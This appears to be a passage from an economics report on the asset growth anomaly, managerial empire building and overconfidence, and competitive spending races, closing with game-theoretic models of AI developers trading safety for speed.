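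Fu's finding that outside financing supplied most of the fastest growers' growth fits this account. However, Cooper and colleagues found that, like the fastest growers, companies in the slowest-growing tenth issued more shares than those in the middle eight groups and were younger and less profitable. Many of these slow growers were presumably selling shares to survive.

Poor returns after a share issue do not prove overpricing, either. Companies that issue shares tend to invest more, since they have to use the money for something, and q-theory implies lower returns for companies that invest more. *Anomalies* (Li, Livdan and Zhang, 2009) shows that a simple q-theory model reproduces both the waves of share issues in good times and the long stretch of poor returns that follows them.

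### Arbitrage limits against investment frictions

Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations by testing whether anomalies are larger where investment frictions are greater or where arbitrage is more limited. Li and Zhang (2010), in *Does q-theory with investment frictions explain anomalies in the cross section*, measured investment frictions by how hard it was for companies to raise money. They found only weak evidence that the asset growth effect was stronger in companies that had more trouble raising it, and measures of limits to arbitrage did better in direct comparisons. The result is somewhat more credible because Zhang is a leading proponent of q-theory.

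Lam and Wei (2011), in *Limits-to-arbitrage, investment frictions, and the asset growth anomaly*, used a wider set of measures. They measured limits to arbitrage by trading costs, volatility, uncertainty about the company's value, and the sophistication of its shareholders. They measured investment frictions by age, size, dividend payouts, and whether the company had a credit rating. They split US companies into groups by one measure at a time and compared how strongly asset growth predicted returns in each group. The two explanations received similar support, even in direct comparisons. The evidence was weaker when larger companies had more weight. According to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Wei worked, only company-specific share price volatility (a measure of arbitrage limits) and company age (a measure of investment frictions) then had a reliable effect.

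In 2020 Lam, Li and colleagues returned to the question with data from 1963 to 2017. They combined ten measures of arbitrage limits into one score, AF, and four measures of investment frictions into another, IF. They then estimated a regression of the form

return = … + b·(investment × AF) + c·(investment × IF) + …

A negative b means that heavy investment is followed by especially low returns where arbitrage is difficult, and a negative c means the same where frictions are high. Each test had 50 versions, combining five measures of investment, five of profitability, and either equal or size weights. Arbitrage limits had a statistically significant effect of the expected sign in 40 versions, while investment frictions did in only 7.

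That result depends on how two measures of volatility, one of the share price and one of cash flow, are classified. Lam, Li and colleagues had put both under arbitrage limits. But a volatile company is also more likely to default and will find it harder to raise money, so volatility is also a reasonable measure of investment frictions. When they moved both measures to the investment frictions score, the result reversed, with 24 versions supporting investment frictions and 19 supporting arbitrage limits.

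| Score containing the two volatility measures | Weights | Versions supporting arbitrage limits | Versions supporting investment frictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage limits | Equal | 25 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Arbitrage limits | Size | 15 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Investment frictions | Equal | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Investment frictions | Size | 9 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

The two original scores had a correlation of 0.57, so a company that ranks high on one usually ranks high on the other. The comparison also favored the score that averages ten imperfect measures over the one that averages four, because averaging more measures reduces noise and a less noisy score tends to do better. The 50 versions reuse the same companies and years, so they are not 50 separate pieces of evidence.

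Overlapping measures also weaken the evidence for extrapolation. Cai and colleagues treat low dividends as a sign of a growing company that excites investors, while Lam and Wei treat them as a sign of investment frictions. Cai and colleagues' results held in most cases when they controlled for seven measures of arbitrage limits and frictions, but those measures did not include dividends.

Both obstacles may also matter at once. Marginal Revolution's *q-Factors and Investment CAPM* (2019) suggests that overpricing lasts when new investment does not come in to exploit it. If so, a larger anomaly among companies with high investment frictions would support mispricing as much as q-theory, and the tests could not distinguish the two explanations even with perfect measures.

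### Companies that keep expanding

Lam and Wei (2012), in *Asset Growth Reversals and Investment Anomalies*, took another approach by looking at what fast growers did next. They reasoned that under q-theory, fast growers should earn low returns whether or not they keep expanding. If managers are building empires and investors are slow to notice, the companies that keep expanding should do worst because they waste more money. If investors have extrapolated, the companies that stop growing should do worst because they disappoint.

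One study sorted US companies from 1971 to 2009 into fifths by asset growth, and sorted each fifth again by growth in the following year. Among the fastest growers, the companies that grew least the next year earned 2.37% a month less than their risk would predict, when all companies were weighted equally. Those that kept growing fastest earned 1.12% a month more. When companies were weighted by size, the figures were −1.84% and +0.79%. Fast growers as a group did badly because of the companies whose growth reversed.

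Extrapolation implies this pattern, but the test has a serious flaw because it relies on a company's growth over the rest of the year, which nobody knows in June. If demand turns out to be strong, the company will expand and its share price will rise, whatever investors believed beforehand. Lam and Wei therefore repeated the test using growth forecasts based on information such as recent returns, valuation and share issues. Fast growers with high forecast growth still did not underperform. Those with low forecast growth did, but for total asset growth the size-weighted result was no longer reliable once they adjusted for risk.

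Even the forecast version is less damaging to q-theory than Lam and Wei suggest. A company with a high growth forecast probably also has a high expected payoff, and in the two-period model a higher payoff raises the expected return at a given level of investment. The results are stronger evidence against the idea that investors are slow to notice empire building, since continued expansion should then have made returns worse.

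### What each account implies about managers

If q-theory is right, boards have no overinvestment to discipline. A board that capped spending at a fast-growing company would turn down projects that earn their cost of capital, making shareholders poorer. Zhang has since relaxed the claim that managers choose exactly the right level of investment. In the 2024 work, companies follow rules of thumb and only come close to that level, so individual companies may spend too much or too little.

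If investors extrapolate, they may be the only ones making an error. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that a well-informed observer would value at $11 billion. Excited investors think it is worth $15 billion and add $5 billion to the company's market value. When they learn the truth, the company loses $4 billion of that, and its shares underperform. The data centre was still a good investment, and cancelling it would have cost shareholders $1 billion.

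Managers may share investors' excitement. Zhang doubts explanations that rest on biased investors, asking why investors should be more prone to bias than managers when both come from the same population. But managers could equally be biased too, in which case they may overinvest without meaning to.

Selling overpriced shares is harder to judge because shareholders' interests differ. In the earlier example, existing shareholders gained even when managers spent the money on a bad project, at the expense of the people who bought the new shares. A board that looks after existing shareholders has good reason to approve the sale and should object only to the project.

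## Empire building and overconfidence as explanations

Overinvestment can explain the asset growth anomaly only if investors are slow to notice it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a project worth $8 billion. If investors see this at once, the company's market value falls by $2 billion on the day of the announcement, and a researcher who starts measuring returns the following July finds nothing unusual. If investors think the project is worth $10 billion, shareholders bear the loss over the next few years through disappointing returns. Low later returns are therefore only indirect evidence about managers, and some of the most useful tests are based instead on what managers do with the money.

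### Why cash-rich companies might waste money

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, starts from the premise that managers gain when a company grows past the size that is best for its shareholders. Growth gives managers more power by putting more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Middle managers also want growth because companies usually reward them with promotions instead of yearly bonuses, and promotions require new posts.

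Jensen's next premise is that a company that keeps its spare cash can build without investors' approval. If it pays the cash out to shareholders instead, it has to go back to investors when it wants to build something, and they can examine the plan and refuse.

Competition should discourage waste, since a wasteful company loses business to rivals with lower costs. Jensen argues that this pressure is weaker in new activities and in those that earn large rents, meaning returns above what the same resources could earn elsewhere. Rents also generate free cash flow, so competition often does the least to restrain the companies with the most money to waste.

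If this is right, waste should be concentrated in companies with large cash flows and few good projects, especially in industries that need to shrink. Jensen expects less waste at a fast-growing company with very profitable projects and no free cash flow, because it has to keep raising money from investors, who judge its plans.

Jensen's main example is the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies expanded. Then consumption fell while interest rates and exploration costs rose, which left the industry with more reserves and refineries than it needed. Profits stayed high because existing wells earned more, but the return on drilling new wells had dropped. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring and bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, and Exxon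 acquired Vydec, which made office equipment.

Jensen cites estimates that each dollar the industry spent finding and developing oil produced reserves worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. These figures may partly reflect bad luck, which Jensen concedes was one reason the acquisitions failed. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella's evidence is less open to hindsight, because they measured how share prices moved when companies announced changes in their spending plans between 1975 and 1981. Oil companies' shares fell when they announced more exploration and rose when they announced less. Industrial companies' shares rose when they announced more spending and fell when they announced less.

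Jensen uses the oil result as evidence of waste. Aggarwal and Samwick (2003), in *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, cite the same researchers' work as evidence that companies invest too little. Investors at the time evidently thought oil companies were overspending but industrial companies in general were not. The oil result shows that investors noticed at least some of the waste immediately, so it is a poor model for an anomaly that depends on investors being slow to notice waste.

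### Returns after heavy capital spending

Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, looked for Jensen's pattern in stock returns. The stocks of companies that had substantially raised their capital spending later returned less than comparable investments. The shortfall was larger among companies with high cash flows and low debt, whose managers have the most freedom to spend. It was statistically significant only in periods when hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, were less common. The threat of a takeover should discourage waste, because a hostile buyer can dismiss the managers responsible. Titman and colleagues concluded that investors react too little to signs of empire building.

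The effect was stronger among companies with plenty of cash and little debt. This doesn't fit q-theory well, because q-theory predicts the strongest effect where companies have the most trouble raising money, and these companies should have the least. Mispricing fits better, since investors may be most overoptimistic about companies whose cash flows have been strong.

The takeover result is weaker evidence than it seems. Hostile takeovers came in waves, including one in the 1980s, so the comparison depends on a few periods, however many companies it includes. Interest rates and investors' moods also changed between those periods. The conclusion about slow investors fits poorly with Lam and Wei's finding that the fast-growing companies that did badly were those whose growth reversed.

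### Measuring overinvestment from company accounts

In a 2006 study, the accounting researcher Scott Richardson estimated overinvestment from company accounts, which avoided the question of what investors notice. Richardson took each company's total investment and subtracted maintenance, using depreciation and amortisation (the yearly accounting charge for ageing assets) as the estimate. The average company spent 5.7% of its assets on maintenance and 7.4% on new investment, or 13.1% in total. Richardson then predicted each company's normal new investment from its growth opportunities, past investment and other characteristics, and counted anything above the prediction as overinvestment. Richardson defined free cash flow as the cash left after maintenance and the predicted new investment, which is close to Jensen's definition.

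Suppose a company has $10 billion of assets and invests the average amount, with $0.74 billion going to new projects. If the model predicts $0.6 billion of new investment, the company has overinvested by $0.14 billion. If its operations produced $1.5 billion of cash, its free cash flow is $1.5 billion minus $0.57 billion of maintenance and $0.6 billion of predicted investment, or $0.33 billion.

Overinvestment was concentrated in the companies with the most free cash flow, as Jensen had predicted. It was lower in companies with certain governance arrangements, such as activist shareholders (investors who press managers to change course).

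Richardson's measure shows whether a company spent more than similar companies, not whether its projects covered their cost of capital. The estimates average zero across all companies by construction, so the measure would not detect it if every company spent 10% too much. A company with excellent projects that the model doesn't account for will also look like an overinvestor.

That kind of error distorts both overinvestment and free cash flow, because Richardson subtracts predicted investment in calculating each. If the company in the example really had good uses for all $0.74 billion, its true overinvestment was zero and its true free cash flow was $0.19 billion. The low prediction added $0.14 billion to both figures. Errors like this would make overinvestment and free cash flow rise together even if no manager wasted any money. Richardson argues that the measure only has to be correlated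 with true overinvestment, and that the results survived several changes to the prediction model. This defence is more reassuring about random noise than about an error that affects both measures.

Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, accepted that companies' investment responds too strongly to their current cash flow but doubted that Richardson had identified the reason. A company with good projects may be unable to raise money on reasonable terms because outsiders cannot tell that the projects are good. When cash comes in, the company invests more, which should benefit its shareholders. Jensen also predicted that cash leads to more investment, but in his theory the extra investment harms them.

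*A balancing act*, a study of Chinese listed companies that uses Richardson's measure, helps separate the two explanations. Among overinvesting companies, the link between free cash flow and excess spending was stronger where there were more signs of conflict between managers and shareholders, as Jensen would expect. However, the study has the same weaknesses as the measure it uses.

### Managers with a larger stake

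Managers may also dislike investing. A new factory means more people to hire and more problems to supervise, and a manager who gets little of the profit may decide it is not worth the trouble. Aggarwal and Samwick built a model that allows for both managers who like investing and managers who dislike it.

In the part of the model that concerns investment, a company that invests I gains I − I²/(2m), after subtracting the amount invested. The gain is largest when I equals m, so m is the right amount to invest. The manager has a stake α in the company, which covers shares, options and anything else that ties the manager's wealth to the company's performance. Each dollar of investment is also worth B to the manager personally, where B is positive for an empire builder and negative for someone who dislikes the extra work. The manager chooses I to maximise

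α(I − I²/(2m)) + B·I

which gives

I = m(1 + B/α)

A larger stake brings investment closer to m in both cases. Suppose m is $100 million and B is one cent per dollar invested, either as a benefit or as a cost.

| Manager's stake | Empire builder invests ($ million) | Reluctant manager invests ($ million) | Company's gain in either case ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 80 | 48 |
| 10% | 110 | 90 | 49.5 |

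A company does better when its manager has a larger stake, whether the manager is an empire builder or is reluctant to invest. Researchers therefore cannot tell from improved performance alone whether managers were spending too much or too little. They also have to look at investment, which falls as an empire builder's stake grows and rises as a reluctant manager's stake grows.

Boards complicate this test because they choose the stake. A board may grant a larger stake to a chief executive it knows is a keen empire builder, but in the model the larger stake never fully offsets the stronger desire to invest. Companies whose managers hold larger stakes would then invest more and perform worse. If managers are reluctant to invest, the same process would make companies with larger stakes invest less and perform worse. Whether or not boards set stakes this way, investment and performance move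 in opposite directions if managers are empire builders and in the same direction if they are reluctant, provided that the companies have equally good opportunities.

Aggarwal and Samwick tested the empire-building explanation on 2,227 US companies between 1993 and 2001. For each company, they measured how much the top executives would gain through their shares and options if shareholders' wealth rose. The median team stood to gain 3.6 cents for each extra dollar. Investment and performance both rose with this stake, including when they compared each company only with itself in other years. In that comparison, a stake ten percentage points larger went with extra investment equal to 1.7% of the company's fixed assets, where the average was about 26% a year. It also went with a 0.14 increase in their measure of performance, the ratio of the company's market value to the book value of its assets.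 They concluded that these companies, if anything, tended to invest too little, and they found no support for empire building.

This is strong evidence against the view that empire building is normal in large companies, but it assumes that the companies being compared have equally good opportunities. When a company's prospects improve, its market value and investment rise, and in the model its board has reason to grant managers a larger stake. Aggarwal and Samwick acknowledge that all three would then move together even if managers were mild empire builders. They control for changing prospects mainly with the ratio of a company's cash flow to its capital. But a company's prospects can improve years before its cash flow does, and their data include the technology boom of the late 1990s, when many companies were in that position.

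Christopher Hennessy and Amnon Levy reached the opposite conclusion in 2002, rejecting the reluctance explanation in favour of empire building. They treated founders who were still running their companies as the likely empire builders. Aggarwal and Samwick object that the study had 808 observations, compared with 12,896 in their own, and did not examine performance. Founder status is also an imperfect proxy for empire building, because a founder might invest heavily out of a love of size or out of sincere faith in the company.

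### Managers who prefer a quiet life

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) uses something closer to an experiment. From 1985, many US states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's prior approval could not merge with the company or sell its assets for three to five years. Buyers at the time often planned to repay their loans by selling those assets, so the laws gave managers something close to a veto over hostile takeovers.

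Each law protected companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. If one factory in New York belonged to a company incorporated in Delaware and another to a company incorporated in California, Delaware's 1988 law made only the Delaware company's managers safer, while both factories faced the same local economy. Bertrand and Mullainathan made such comparisons across US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

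Managers protected from takeovers opened or acquired fewer plants, whereas empire builders would have expanded. The yearly rate of new plants fell by about two percentage points, from nearly 7%. These managers also closed or sold fewer old plants, and Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant change in capital spending or company size. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff, while the return on capital fell by almost a percentage point and productivity slipped relative to other plants in the same industry. The managers cost their shareholders money, apparently by avoiding difficult decisions such as shutting a plant, confronting a union or starting something new.

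The results on size are less precise than those on plants. The companies' capital stock rose by an estimated 2.2%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 7%, so a modest expansion could have gone undetected. The drop in new plants is harder to reconcile with empire building, because an empire builder would have opened more.

Bertrand and Mullainathan describe the average manager, while Jensen's theory is about companies with too much cash and too few good projects. If one protected company in ten had an empire builder in charge and the rest had managers who wanted an easy life, the average manager would seem to want an easy life. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that this may be why research on acquisitions gives a different impression. Researchers who study companies that bought other companies will find many empire builders among them. In a 1989 study, the worst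 deals came from managers with small stakes in their own companies.

Management buyouts test the theory in the other direction, since managers who buy their own company acquire a much larger stake and usually a lot of debt. In a 1989 study of 76 buyouts, which Aggarwal and Samwick cite, Steven Kaplan found that profitability rose and capital spending fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan warn that buyers may choose companies whose prospects are already improving and whose profits would have risen anyway. Improving prospects would not explain the fall in capital spending, which fits Jensen's theory better. But a company with heavy debts may also cancel projects that were worth doing.

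### Comparisons between countries

If weak corporate governance (the rules and institutions that hold managers to account) caused the asset growth anomaly, the anomaly should be larger in countries where governance is weaker. Titman, Wei and Xie (2013) found that its size differed greatly between countries but was not associated with governance. It was larger in countries with more developed financial markets. Although their 2004 paper had pointed to empire building, they judged the international evidence inconsistent with bad governance and overinvestment. They thought it fitted q-theory, with managers in developed markets more willing or better able to match their spending to the cost of capital.

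This is evidence against the combination of wasteful managers and investors who are slow to notice the waste, but it is weaker evidence against wasteful managers alone. Investors in a country with notoriously bad governance probably expect waste and pay less for shares from the start. Researchers would then find no later disappointment, however much money managers wasted.

Mortal and Schill (2015) reported a similar result for acquisitions. Companies under weak monitoring tend to have poor stock returns after they buy other companies. This could be a sign of empire building, but they found that growth in the buyer's assets explains the poor returns more precisely. Whatever causes low returns after asset growth in general probably causes these too, so the acquisitions are not separate evidence for empire building.

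Governance does seem to matter for one part of the effect. Lydia Diamantopoulou's 2020 thesis on European stocks split asset growth into real growth and a remainder that reflects accounting distortions and falling efficiency. The remainder predicted returns more strongly in countries where governance was weaker and managers had more freedom in their accounting, while real growth predicted them more strongly where markets were more efficient. Together with O'Donovan's findings on earnings management, these results suggest that poorly supervised managers contribute to the anomaly more by making their accounts look better than by overinvesting.

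### Prestige and conviction

Two chief executives each approve the $10 billion data centre described earlier, which loses shareholders about $523 million at a 10% cost of capital. One knows the project will lose money but values the prestige of running a bigger company at $8 million. The other expects its receipts to be 10% higher than a well-informed observer would, and so calculates a net present value of about plus $425 million.

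The prestige seeker with a 1% stake builds because they value the prestige at $8 million, more than their $5.2 million share of the loss. If the board raises their stake to 3%, their share of the loss rises to $15.7 million and they cancel the project. The believer expects to gain about $4.2 million with a 1% stake and $12.7 million with 3%, so the larger stake gives them even more reason to build. A larger stake might make the believer a little more cautious, because more of their wealth would depend on one company, but it would not correct their forecast.

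Incentive pay therefore restrains managers who invest for prestige but not those who believe in their investments. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) makes this point about overconfident managers in general. They already believe they are acting in shareholders' interests, so aligning their interests more closely with shareholders' changes little.

In Malmendier and Tate's model, overconfidence leads to overinvestment. An investment of I brings in R(I), and each extra dollar brings in less than the one before. Ignoring interest, the company should invest until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. An overconfident chief executive expects R(I)(1 + Δ), where Δ is the size of the overestimate, and so invests until the last dollar actually brings in only 1/(1 + Δ) dollars.

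For example, suppose R(I) is 20√I, in millions of dollars. The best choice is to invest $100 million, which brings in $200 million. A chief executive who overestimates R(I) by 20% will invest $144 million, which brings in $240 million. The extra $44 million brings in only $40 million, which destroys $4 million of value. The chief executive thinks it brings in $48 million and creates $4 million.

Overconfident managers should overinvest when they have plenty of cash and hold back when they would have to sell shares. Suppose the company's shares trade at $10 and the chief executive thinks they are worth $12. Selling new shares would then seem like giving buyers $2 per share, so a chief executive who has run out of cash and safe borrowing will cut back on investment. Jensen's managers also prefer to spend internal cash, but they do so to avoid scrutiny, not because they think the market undervalues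 their company's shares.

This makes overconfidence hard to detect in a company's investment record, so Malmendier and Tate looked at what chief executives did with their own money. Chief executives cannot sell their stock options or hedge them by short-selling the company's shares, and their salary, reputation and wealth already depend heavily on the company. A cautious chief executive should therefore exercise the options fairly early, once the share price has risen enough, and invest the proceeds more widely. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they repeatedly held options for too long, kept them until they expired (typically after ten years), or habitually bought more of the company's shares. Someone who knew they were wasting shareholders' money would have little reason to do any of these things.

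Chief executives who held on might also have known something the market did not. But Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, these executives did not significantly beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large US companies from 1980 to 1994 and found that investment rose and fell with cash flow significantly more under overconfident chief executives than under others. The difference was greatest in companies that depended on selling shares to raise money, as their model predicts. These results show that overconfident managers invest differently, but do not measure how much value those managers destroyed. Investment can be sensitive to cash flow because a chief executive overinvests in good years or passes up good projects in lean years. In one version of the model, chief executives who are more overconfident about the company's existing business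 than about new projects invest too little.

Overconfidence may also account for part of Aggarwal and Samwick's findings. An overconfident chief executive who refuses to sell shares or exercise options ends up with a large stake and, if the company has cash, tends to invest heavily. Investment would then rise with the stake even though the stake did not motivate it. It is less clear why performance would rise too, unless investors shared the chief executive's optimism and bid up the share price.

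Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed top managers from one company to another and found that individual managers accounted for a significant part of the differences in companies' investment. Their method does not distinguish managers who want a larger company from those who believe in their projects. Malmendier and Tate add that boards may deliberately choose overconfident chief executives, perhaps because they want someone bold. Such a board has accepted the risk of overinvestment, knowingly or not, and needs a way to control it that does not depend on pay.

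Outside pressure may limit overinvestment. *The impact of shareholder intervention on overinvestment of free cash flow* (2021) studied US companies from 1996 to 2014 and found that the threat of shareholder intervention reduced overinvestment by overconfident chief executives. Shareholders who make their own forecasts can object to a bad project without knowing whether the chief executive wants prestige or believes in the project.

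## Spending races between firms

When firms are in a spending race, their managers can spend too much as a group even if they don't care about the size of their companies and judge projects accurately. A shareholder looking at any one firm would find nothing wrong with its spending.

### A contest between four firms

Four identical firms compete for a market worth $800 billion in today's money, and one of them will win all of it. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend S has an expected profit, in billions of dollars, of

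800 × x/(x + S) − x

It should keep spending until the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

x = √(800 × S) − S

If the three rivals spend $150 billion each, S is 450, the square root is 600, and the firm's best choice is also $150 billion. So when all four spend $150 billion, none can do better by changing its own plan, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The firms spend a total of $600 billion. Each has a 25% chance of winning, which is worth $200 billion, so its expected profit is $50 billion.

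If all four firms halve their spending to $75 billion, their odds of winning stay the same and each firm's expected profit rises to $125 billion. But at that level, an extra dollar of spending raises a firm's expected winnings by about two dollars. If its three rivals stay at $75 billion, a firm maximizes its expected profit by spending about $199 billion. Its chance of winning rises to 47% and its expected profit to about $176 billion, while each rival's expected profit falls to about $66 billion. Every firm has the same incentive to do this, so an agreement to cut spending will probably collapse if nobody can enforce it.

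Judged individually, no firm is overinvesting, because each firm's spending has an expected net present value of $50 billion. The spending is wasteful only for the industry as a whole, and the waste grows with the number of firms. Two firms would spend $400 billion in total, while ten would spend $720 billion and expect a profit of only $8 billion each.

### Changing the assumptions

In the contest, spending only shifts the odds of winning, but in practice it also produces things people want to buy. Suppose that every dollar a firm spends earns back 50 cents from products that sell no matter who wins. The net cost of each dollar is then 50 cents, so each firm doubles its spending to $300 billion and its expected profit stays at $50 billion. If all four firms halved their spending, each would expect a profit of $125 billion, the same as without the product revenue.

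Customers may still gain from such a race. Gilbert notes in a review of research on competition and innovation that, according to studies, research and development (R&D) returns more to society than to the firm that pays for it.

The four firms would spend just as much, and expect to earn just as much, if they split the $800 billion in proportion to their spending instead of one firm taking it all. Spending falls only if the firms' shares of part of the market don't depend on what they spend. If they split $400 billion equally whatever they spend, they compete for the other $400 billion, spend $75 billion each and expect to earn $125 billion each.

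Misjudging the value of a market matters more in a race than for a firm with no rivals. The four firms have spent $600 billion to win a market they expected to be worth $800 billion, so they would make no combined profit if it were worth 25% less. If it were worth $480 billion, they would lose $120 billion between them.

### Patent races and excess entry

Research spending can also make an invention arrive sooner. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modelled a race in which each firm pays for a project with a random completion date and the first to finish wins the prize. Spending more makes an early finish more likely, and a firm's chance of finishing first is its share of all firms' combined rate of progress.

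Suppose four labs, each succeeding at a rate of 10% a year, compete for a prize worth $100 billion on the day someone wins it. The average wait is two and a half years, and at a discount rate of 10% the prize has an expected value today of $80 billion. A fifth lab with the same success rate cuts the average wait to two years and raises that value to about $83.3 billion. The industry gains only $3.3 billion, but the fifth lab expects a fifth of the total, about $16.7 billion, mostly at the expense of the other four. It will join even if its research costs $15 billion. At that cost, society gains from its entry only if the invention is worth more than $450 billion to everyone together, four and a half times the prize.

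In Loury's model, each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the invention still arrives sooner. Firms spend more than would be best for them jointly, and too many enter. These results don't count any benefit to society beyond the prize. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* allows that some duplicated research is worthwhile, because two uncertain projects are more likely to succeed than one, but finds that competing firms may duplicate too much.

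In other models, competition can slow innovation or leave the amount of research unchanged. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly past the social optimum, while competition in selling existing products slows it down. In *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of two AI developers that choose capabilities and then prices, competition can likewise reduce what a developer earns from extra capability. In Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the amount of research doesn't depend on the number of firms and is below the social optimum.

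The disagreement is largely about what happens when two firms succeed. In Loury's model, the first to finish keeps the whole prize. Sah and Stiglitz assume that successful rivals undercut each other until none makes a profit, so a project is profitable only if every rival fails. The case that firms will spend too much is stronger when successful firms can keep more of the prize despite competing with each other.

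Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, studied firms that must each pay a fixed cost to enter a market. A new firm makes part of its profit by taking sales from existing firms ("business stealing"), so too many firms may enter. In their example with identical products, seven firms enter where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best.

However, with seven firms instead of three, society loses only 7.8% of the maximum value the market could yield, partly because the extra competition lowers prices. Mankiw and Whinston also show that an industry can have too few firms when products differ, because a new firm then adds variety that is worth more to customers than they pay for it.

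### Neglecting rivals' plans

The firms in the contest know exactly what their rivals will do, but real firms may not. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) studies dry bulk shipping, which carries loose cargo such as grain and ore. When earnings were high, used ships were expensive, owners invested heavily in new ones, and later returns were low. Greenwood and Hanson's explanation is that owners expected high earnings to last longer than they did and did not fully account for the ships their competitors were ordering.

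Low returns after a boom could also mean that owners were willing to accept lower returns, as in q-theory. Still, it is plausible that firms neglect their competitors, and doing so can greatly reduce their profits. Suppose each of the four firms in the contest wrongly expects each of the others to spend $75 billion. Each then spends $199 billion and expects a profit of $176 billion. Together they spend $797 billion on an $800 billion prize, and each firm's true expected profit is less than $1 billion.

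Unlike the original contest, this version involves ordinary overinvestment, since a well-informed observer would have counted the rivals' plans. Better information could correct it, whereas firms in the original contest race despite having perfect information.

### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable for the internet traffic they expected. They spent more than $500 billion, according to Sparkline, but Alderson's *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* puts spending between 1995 and 2000 at about $2 trillion. These figures differ so much that comparisons with the size of today's AI spending are unreliable.

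Demand grew more slowly than the companies had projected, prices collapsed, and the industry had too much capacity for years. TechCentral.ie reports that US shareholders lost roughly $2 trillion and half a million workers lost their jobs. The venture investor Tunguz counts 47 local carriers that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, after the industry overbuilt by $60 billion.

Tunguz blames identical business models that saturated the market, along with a sudden collapse in funding. The first cause resembles excess entry, since a carrier that copies another's network and sells to the same customers takes much of its revenue from that rival. Equipment makers also kept the race going by lending carriers money to buy their products, and Lucent alone committed $8.1 billion. According to Tunguz, lenders failed to collect between 33% and 80% of these loans.

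The boom fits several explanations. Sparkline emphasizes overoptimistic forecasts, which would mean the firms overestimated the prize. But carriers would also have gone bankrupt if they had ignored their rivals' building plans, and some would have failed even if they had judged the risks correctly and made a reasonable bet. The 47 failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 47 independent ones, because all the carriers depended on the same demand for internet traffic.

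A popular figure for how little of the networks was in use is also misleading. Tunguz writes that they were using less than 0.002% of their available capacity, with room for a 60,000-fold increase in speed. Those are probably the same fact, since one part in 60,000 is about 0.0017%. If so, the figure compares traffic with the most that fibre could ever carry, which doesn't help much in judging how many cables the companies should have laid.

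According to TechCentral, traffic grew to use much of the new capacity over the following two decades, although the spending took a very long time to pay off. The cables were still usable when demand arrived, but AI servers generally last about six years, so unused ones would lose much of their value before demand caught up.

### Racing teams and safety

Firms in a race may sacrifice safety as well as money. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

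A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The extra risk matters to the team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the cut costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the two are equal:

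s = μ/(e × n)

with s never above 1. Twice as many teams means half as much safety. The table applies the formulas for all three of their information cases, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. If μ is 10, so that skill counts for far more than skimping on safety, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

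A more recent model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds more risk with more competitors. In its illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. But the 75% is an input, and the other two figures depend on it.

In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, a commenter objected that an AI system may need some safety just to be useful, so teams would supply it anyway. This is a fair point about failures that customers notice quickly, but it is less reassuring about a disaster that comes without warning. The discussion also included the idea of adding a regulator to the model.

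The teams in that model also choose their safety levels once and cannot react to one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each see when the other stops developing. Developing further raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When one firm stops, its rival sees this and no longer needs to keep up. In every equilibrium, both firms stop by the point where the growth in profit from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped no longer exceeds the risk of disaster.

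If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may race until a disaster happens. Firms in this model are therefore safer when they know whether a rival has stopped, whereas teams in the older model were more dangerous when they knew a rival's capability. Trust also matters, because neither firm stops if each thinks the other will probably never stop.

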